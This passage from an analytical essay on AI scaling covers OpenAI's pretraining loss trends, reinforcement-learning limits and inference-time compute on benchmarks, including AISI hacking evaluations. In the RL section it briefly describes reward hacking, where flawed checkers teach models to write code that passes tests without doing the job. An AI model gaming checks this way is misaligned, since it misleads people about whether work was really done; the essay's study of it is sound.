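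GPT-4.5 is the exception, because OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In the original Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which is 30% of GPT-4's loss above the floor only if the floor is near 0.80. The floor must be lower than that, because OpenAI has since trained models with losses well below 0.80. If the floor is 0.6, GPT-4.5 should have reached a loss of about 0.82, and its actual improvement is what the fit predicts for about twice GPT-4's compute.

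By this calculation, the 2024 reports were right that Orion (GPT-4.5) improved on GPT-4 by clearly less than its compute should have delivered. OpenAI's methods had also advanced in the two years between the models, which makes the shortfall larger. But the calculation takes its exponent from experiments on general text, and performance on code may scale differently. GPT-4.5 may also have trained on a smaller proportion of code than GPT-4, in which case a test on code would understate its progress.

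Microsoft's later MAI-2 reached 0.819 on the same files, and OpenAI itself went far lower, so GPT-4.5 had not hit a permanent limit near 0.87. Its poor result came from one large run, which isn't enough to establish a law of diminishing returns.

### How sharp is the break in 2026?

METR used OpenAI's chart to estimate how fast pretraining loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) excluded OpenAI's internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the slopes and the breakpoint's date together so that the lines pass as close as possible to the points. The break fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

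At the later rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. At the earlier rate, the same fall would have taken more than five years. This is surprising because, under the scaling law, the loss should fall a little less each year if compute and methods improve by a constant factor every year. Even a steady decline would have been better than expected, and the decline accelerated.

The figure of 7.1 is uncertain. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The model has two slopes and a movable break but is fitted to only twelve points, several of which share a pretrained model. The first line also averages two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for years apart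 from GPT-4.5. The pace of 2026 looks much less extraordinary when compared with the pace up to GPT-4.

The chart also plots against date, whereas a scaling law would plot against compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau, but would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, an outsider can see that OpenAI's base models improved rapidly in 2026, but not whether each unit of compute produced more improvement than before. OpenAI could have produced the same fall by using far more compute with no gain in efficiency.

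### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but allows that it is possible, noting that OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way and admits that the test sample is small.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so some of them can cover more text. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new one cuts the same file into 970 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 0.94, so a reader comparing the averages would think it was worse.

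If OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer, the switch would have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was and the later break sharper. It would also explain part of GPT-4.5's shortfall. To explain the whole shortfall at a floor of 0.6, the new tokenizer would need to fit about 7% more of OpenAI's code into each token. But the switch can't have caused the fall in 2026, which came long afterward. A tokenizer change could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces.

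A small sample could easily blur the difference between 0.902 and 0.904, but it is unlikely to have produced the break. If the loss on individual tokens varies with a standard deviation of about 2, the average over 10,000 tokens would be uncertain by about 0.02. The fall from GPT-4.5 to the mathematics model is nearly six times as large. The true uncertainty is somewhat more than 0.02 because tokens within a file are not independent. However, all the models were scored on the same files, so a hard file raises every score, and the differences between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

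I would worry more about what the sample consists of.

A model that has trained on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's, will do better on this test without improving as much on other text. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3 saw so little code that their scores on it would be a poor proxy for their general ability. If developers raised the share of code in their training text to build better programming agents, part of the fall in 2026 might be specific to code.

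Microsoft's result is the best available check on whether the fall in loss is real. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 reached a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set. He put this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Because a second developer has also gone well below GPT-4.5's loss on the same files, the fall is less likely to come from a quirk in how OpenAI trains or scores its models. The check isn't fully independent, since Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, and a shift towards code at both companies could still explain the fall.

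Suleyman suggests using bits per byte to compare results from companies with different tokenizers. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. If OpenAI published its 13 results in that unit, it would settle the tokenizer question. Results on ordinary prose would show how much of the break is specific to code.

### Catching up or speeding up?

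If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw argues that it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the fixes then arrived together. The break in METR's fit comes close to March 2026, when OpenAI was preparing Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates are that a very large training run takes three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of accumulated improvements and then scale up in a few overlapping steps, using chips it had acquired in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

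A rough calculation supports gw. If OpenAI had raised its pretraining compute 2.5x a year after GPT-4 and improved its methods 3x a year, both modest rates for the field, its effective compute would have grown about 1,200x in three and a half years. With a floor of 0.6, the scaling law would then put the loss at about 0.70 by the autumn of 2026. The actual loss was about 0.76. Even after its steep fall, OpenAI's loss was still higher than steady progress would have made it, so the fall doesn't require a faster underlying trend.

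OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. OpenAI knows far more about its training runs than anyone else does. It also has no obvious reason to play down what automation has done so far, since it thinks AI could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

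The main evidence for a real acceleration is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. If AI is speeding up research at one leading company, it is probably doing so at another. But a doubling is much smaller than a factor of seven, so something specific to OpenAI would still have to explain most of the break.

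Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, in reply to OpenAI. It runs from the first Claude to the most capable system the company uses internally. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's, not the height. According to Techkoll, METR sees signs that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

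One would expect this if both companies gained something from faster research and OpenAI also had a backlog to clear. Anthropic had no such backlog, and its curve bends less. The comparison is also evidence against a general limit on pretraining in 2024 and 2025. If the internet had run out of useful text, or larger models had stopped learning more from it, Anthropic should have had the same trouble at about the same time.

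Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index, both broad measures of capability, shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and on better use of output tokens in different proportions over time. The latter could have kept the indices rising while pretraining stalled, so they didn't visibly jump when it recovered. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

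If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its models' loss should fall more slowly in 2027, as the backlog runs out and progress depends on new chips and new ideas. If AI is increasingly doing the research, loss should keep falling at the same pace or faster. Data up to December 2026 fit a large catch-up plus a smaller acceleration, but they can't show how large the acceleration is.

### Why the unknown floor matters

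All of these calculations depend on the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The floor for OpenAI's code is above zero because nobody could fully predict the names, comments and function order that programmers choose. It must also be below the lowest loss that OpenAI has measured, but OpenAI doesn't know where in that range it is.

The scaling law turns a fall in loss into a multiple of compute. Since the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power of −0.155, the multiple is:

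((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/0.155)

With a floor of 0.4, the fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to the mathematics model's 0.76 gives (0.476/0.36)^6.45, or about 6. The table repeats the calculation for other floors. It also shows what GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's compute, and where OpenAI would have been by the autumn of 2026 with the steady progress described above.

| Assumed floor | Compute multiple implied by the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 | Predicted loss for GPT-4.5 (actual: 0.876) | Loss after steady progress since GPT-4 (actual: about 0.76) |
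|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | about 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The same fall of 0.116 can mean a modest improvement or an enormous one, depending on the floor. The multiples refer to effective compute, which includes gains from better methods. If methods improved 3x a year for the year and a half after GPT-4.5, they contributed a factor of about 5. With a floor of 0.4, OpenAI would then have needed hardly more actual compute than it used for GPT-4.5. With a floor of 0.6, it would have needed six or seven times as much, which is plausible because its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2025 and its chips also improved. With a floor of 0.7, it would have needed about 200 times as much, which is not feasible, so methods would have to have improved at an unprecedented rate.

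Whether pretraining is catching up or speeding up therefore depends partly on the floor, which nobody has measured. If the floor is low, the recovery looks ordinary and GPT-4.5 looks like a serious failure, but if it is high, GPT-4.5 looks only mildly disappointing and the progress of 2026 looks remarkable. The exponent is also uncertain, but it matters less. Using the corrected Chinchilla fit lowers the multiple for a floor of 0.6 from 34 to about 21, while moving the floor from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the multiple thirtyfold.

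OpenAI could narrow the range by training a series of small models with known amounts of compute, measuring each model's loss on the same code and extending the curve. The estimate would still be rough. Two fits to nearly the same Chinchilla experiments gave values for the lowest achievable loss that differed by 0.13, which is more than the drop in loss from GPT-4.5 to the mathematics model.

The floor also limits how long the 2026 trend can last. At a decline of 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.60 in about a year. If the floor is near 0.6, the curve has to flatten well before the year is up, even if OpenAI's research goes as well as it did in 2026. On a chart of loss against time, that flattening would look much like the flat years after GPT-4. An outsider would need to know how much compute went into each model to tell the two apart.

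## How much does reinforcement learning add, and does it run out?

OpenAI's models kept getting more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed for years. Most of that improvement came from RL and from the long answers that RL taught the models to write. Performance in a single RL run plateaus at a level that depends on the model, the tasks and the training method. It is harder to say whether the gains from RL as a whole are running out, because pretraining started improving again in early 2026, just when a slowdown in RL might have become visible.

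### How RL training works

RL works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, and a checker scores them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems per step, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution per attempt.

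Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at one problem are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The procedure subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those numbers. The slightly changed model writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

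Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes the model made and recovered from. These errors average out over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. More attempts don't correct faults in the checker, however. If a program can pass the tests without doing the job, RL will teach the model to write that program. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that flawed reward setups can directly train agents to chase the score.

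### Why RL learns so little from each attempt

In reinforcement learning (RL), a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and the model may write 14,336 tokens before receiving it. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts. At Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9, 14,336 tokens of text contain roughly 40,000 bits that the model failed to predict. RL also needs about a third more compute per token than pretraining, because the model has to write each token before it can learn from it.

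The model learns nothing from many of its attempts. If it tries a problem 16 times and always fails, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 times in 85% of cases, and one with a 0.1% chance will do so in 98% of cases. A model that is 99% reliable will usually succeed all 16 times, which also leaves nothing to reinforce. Learning is fastest on problems of medium difficulty, and the model learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it masters them. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

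But counting bits understates the value of RL. Most of the 40,000 bits are details such as which of two synonyms a writer picked, while the single bit from RL is about whether the model can do the task. So RL has achieved a lot with little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

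### Equal loss, unequal ability

The best evidence on how much RL adds comes from Kaplan's December 2026 reply to OpenAI. He set the pretraining losses of several models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
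| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | measured differently | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same as 3.5 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same as 3.5 | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. On Epoch AI's public index, the record rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the two scales are roughly comparable, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals almost a year and a half of frontier progress at that rate.

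Kaplan concluded that a limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI had proposed as a way to pace AI development, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, probably correctly. But the comparison includes everything that happened after pretraining. OpenAI also trained its reasoning models on selected examples, and the models wrote far more before answering. The 22 points are better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of RL alone, and a fair estimate of its effect combined with the longer reasoning it makes useful.

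### Training or longer answers?

Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from RL training from the gains from longer answers. He compared a model without reasoning training to a reasoning model that had to answer briefly, then compared that reasoning model's brief answers to its answers when it could think at length. He attributed the first gain to training and the second to longer answers. He concluded that most of the improvement came from longer answers and that RL was a very inefficient use of compute. This matters for the plateau question because a developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for every long answer.

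The effects of training and longer answers depend on each other. Suppose the old model scores 40%, and the reasoning model scores 50% with short answers and 80% with long ones. By Ord's method, training accounts for 10 of the 40 points gained. The calculation can also be done in the other order, starting with the old model writing long answers. If it can't make good use of the extra space, it might reach 42%, and training would then account for 38 of the 40 points. RL teaches a model to try another approach or check its work, which helps only when the model has room to do so.

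Critics of Ord's estimate also pointed out that public comparisons mix several changes together. A new model may have a different base, different later training and different test settings, and outsiders can't vary these one at a time. A developer can also train the next model on only the successful long answers, so that it needs less reasoning to get the same result. Ord's split usefully describes particular models in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much RL can contribute in general.

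The Claude figures are weak evidence against the idea that the gains came entirely from longer answers. Claude 3.6 Sonnet had no extended reasoning mode, but it still scored three points higher than 3.5 at almost the same loss. Claude 3.7, which had one, gained another seven points.

### Does RL teach anything new?

OpenAI's Pachocki broadly holds that RL only draws out what a model learned in pretraining. If so, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve.

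In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how much RL adds by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the RL-trained models easily outperformed the base models they came from, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

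A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL might raise its success rate on that problem to 60%, which is a large improvement for a user who asks once but a small one on a test that allows 256 attempts. If RL also lowers the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, the base model scores higher on that test overall.

One reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the longer training uncovered solution strategies that the base model did not have. Both results could be right if short training mostly sharpens old skills and long training builds new ones. But these models are small, and a large base model may already have skills that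 a small one lacks.

I think the distinction between new and more reliable matters less than it seems to, at least for long tasks.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will finish the whole job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. Nobody would run 38,000 attempts at a day's work, and without a reliable checker nobody could pick out the successful one, so this improvement in reliability is in practice a new ability.

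### The ceiling on a single run

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could predict the results of RL as they predict pretraining loss. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 more problems aside and measured how often the model solved them. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

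R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs B was about 2, which means a model makes 10% of its gain by a third of C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. So 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the remaining gap, and there is always more to remove.

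Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's actual results landed close to it. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, so the model was levelling off with about 39% of attempts still failing.

Some mundane engineering details changed the ceiling. The software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains the model on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the margin of error of about 0.02. A team that hadn't found this problem could easily have mistaken a rounding error for a limit of RL. Once the other improvements were in place, the same fix made little difference to the small model, though it still helped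 a larger one.

Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, although those runs improved more slowly at first. Larger batches of problems had the same effect, while runs with small batches eventually stagnated on outside tests. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other changes only affected speed. For example, the model reached much the same ceiling sooner when some chips could generate new attempts without waiting for others to finish updating it.

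The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, and frontier developers change both. The study was also small by their standards. Its largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million on the older H100. The study is good evidence that a given RL run flattens, but we can't infer much from it about where RL at OpenAI or Anthropic would flatten.

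Even the S-shape is open to question at the compute budgets most developers can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only very late in training, and that most budgets can be described by a simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted its data almost perfectly. They also predicted maths results well at up to twice the compute, but coding and planning results were noisier. A developer who has seen only the middle of the curve can't tell from the fit how near the ceiling is.

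### The one-off argument

Even if RL keeps working, its compute cannot keep growing as it did in 2024 and 2025. Vladimir Nesov and Ord have both argued this. RL started from a very small share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times at little cost. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase means a much larger bill:

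| RL compute before and after a tenfold increase, as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09x |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8x |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2x |

R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio would need to increase RL compute 27-fold for the two to be equal. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. At 4x a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, whereas by one estimate it previously took as little as four.

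Nesov suggested in 2025 that this catching-up explained the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons. He thought RL had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the boost ended there, he thought, progress would return to its old pace, less than a year ahead of the long-run trend. Ord, by contrast, expected about another tenfold increase before RL matched pretraining, and a further tenfold after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run of that size. He predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027.

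The argument about costs is sound, but RL compute does not have to stop growing when it matches pretraining compute. Final training runs account for a small part of what the companies spend on research compute, so a company could give RL a larger share if the returns were good enough. Better tasks, better checkers and fixes like the one for rounding errors can also improve results without more compute.

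### What the 2026 models show

Capability growth did not slow when predicted. Epoch AI's record capability score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year both before and after December.

The months before December are the more useful test of RL because GPT-5.2 still had much the same pretraining loss as GPT-4. GPT-5.2 Pro nonetheless scored nearly five points higher than GPT-5 Pro, a difference larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. RL and related methods were evidently still improving the models after the point when Nesov thought the catching-up was almost complete. Some of the gain may come from longer thinking, and it covers only a few months.

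The test is much less reliable from February 2026, when Cotra and Denain found a break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Later models had better pretraining as well as more RL. Anthropic's charts have the same problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an internal model from November 2026 that had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was also well ahead of Fable 5.2 in capability. If the returns to RL had dropped by half during 2026, better pretraining could have hidden the drop.

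Longer-term trends give less support to the idea of a temporary boost. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The timing matches only loosely, since the April change came before OpenAI previewed o1 in September. Still, the faster pace lasted two years, whereas a one-off gain should have faded as RL caught up.

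In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and argued that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with steady progress before and after each change. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration might simply be the result of large-scale reasoning RL arriving later than it did at OpenAI, whereas METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The seven-point rise from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet is some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic was already benefiting considerably from reasoning training in early 2025, though it may have scaled up that training only later.

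RL also has limits that a general index can miss. In the 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that RL could produce expert performance given the right feedback loop, but that this had been conclusively shown only in maths and competitive programming. Ord argues that developers train hardest on tasks that they can check and that customers value or benchmarks measure, so scores may rise faster than ability at everything else.

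Better pretraining may raise the ceiling on what RL can achieve. Khatri and colleagues' larger model had a higher ceiling, and Anthropic's Mythos looks like a frontier example of the same effect. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend of the company's earlier models, while the smaller Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on it. Nesov thinks developers could not have gained this benefit much earlier, because RL on a very large model is inefficient unless many chips share their memory closely. The servers common until 2025 linked 8 chips in this way, and newer racks link 72. With each larger base model that the hardware can handle, RL follows a new and probably higher performance curve, but each attempt the model makes during training costs more to generate.

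## Does longer thinking keep improving answers?

Longer thinking usually improves answers, but with diminishing returns. On many hard tasks, each tenfold increase in the tokens a model may use adds roughly the same number of points, until scores level off. In tests from 2026, scores leveled off before 16,000 tokens on medical questions but were still rising at 50 million tokens on hacking tasks. The difference depends largely on whether the model can find out that an answer is wrong.

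### Three ways to spend the compute

The simplest way to extend a model's thinking is a longer chain of thought, which lets the model check its work and backtrack, as it learned to do through reinforcement learning. Each step can build on the earlier ones, but an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. They can run at the same time, so a hundred attempts can take no longer than one, but they use a hundred times the compute, and no attempt can use the results of the others.

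An agent is a model with tools, such as a programming environment. It writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes the program and tests again. It can run a line of code instead of thinking harder about whether the line is right, so some of the information comes from outside the model. Large projects combine all three methods.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

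1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, 100 attempts give only about a 10% chance of at least one success, and reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts.

The 87% is the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is right. Someone who can't tell which one is right and picks at random will still be right only 2% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore work best when there is a reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of tests.

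The checker also has to be better for harder problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of the model's answers are right (p = 2%), about two thirds of the answers the checker accepts are right. At p = 0.1%, only 9% of them are, because a much larger share of the model's answers are wrong relative to the few that are right.

Without a checker, a developer can take a majority vote among many attempts, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the most common wrong answer, a vote among 100 attempts is right more than 99% of the time. But if 30% are right and 45% make the same mistake, the vote is right only about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and adding more attempts makes it even less accurate.

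The formula also misleads when applied to an average success rate across many tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks if each had a 50% success rate, but they can't solve much more than two thirds if the model consistently fails the other third.

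### The first curves, in 2024

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking. Snell and colleagues reported the same year that longer thinking could help a model more than extra parameters, a result that *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites as background.

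Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, often linearly with the logarithm of that number. METR (2026) quotes this as their main result in a review of ways to measure ability. The review also quotes figures for AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

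A mix of easy and hard problems can explain the straight line. In ten attempts, the model solves most problems on which it succeeds one time in five, and in a hundred it solves most of those on which it succeeds one time in fifty. If each tenfold range of success rates contains about the same number of problems, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems.

Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic checker, performance levelled off after several hundred attempts, whether they chose the answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. By then the most common answer has usually stopped changing, so further attempts don't affect the vote.

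These results changed the argument about a wall in scaling. In a December 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Jack Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that people now also had to count the compute a model uses after training.

### Scores against token budgets in 2026

Most benchmark scores come from a single token budget, so they can't show whether a model would have done better with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change as the budget grows. The work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a run outgrew the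 context window, the software replaced older text with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved.

The gain per tenfold increase in this table follows from the published gains and budgets:

| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Still rising at the largest budget? |
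|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Most newer models, but not Opus 4 or GPT-5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Without feedback, only Opus 4.6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | A few models |
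| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

TerminalBench scores were still improving, with a gain of 1.3 points when the budget grew by about a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. SWE-Bench Pro scores had flattened by the end. Much of the benefit on software tasks comes at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

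Hacking tasks showed the most persistent gains. AISI's main set consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

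AISI also uses a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one, so a flat curve can mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little room left to improve.

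Longer tasks need more tokens, so each increase in the token budget lets agents complete another group of tasks. This helps explain why these curves rise for so long. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows roughly as the human working time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens.

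Older models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failed attempts, so a larger token budget mostly prolonged their failures. Models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically set for hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, though this gain was less consistent.

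A fixed token budget can make progress look slower than it is. In AISI's tests, the best model could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same reliability when given 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### How much depends on feedback

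McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved once the model submitted a right answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so their curves could never fall. In the runs without feedback, the model wasn't told which of its answers was right, but any right answer still counted. When they counted only the first or last submission in those runs, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. A user who receives only the final answer would get less from a large budget than the table suggests.

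Telling the model whether its answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing it to resubmit added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Models seldom ran out of tokens on most of the benchmarks. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger token budget can't help within a single run once the model is only repeating its answer.

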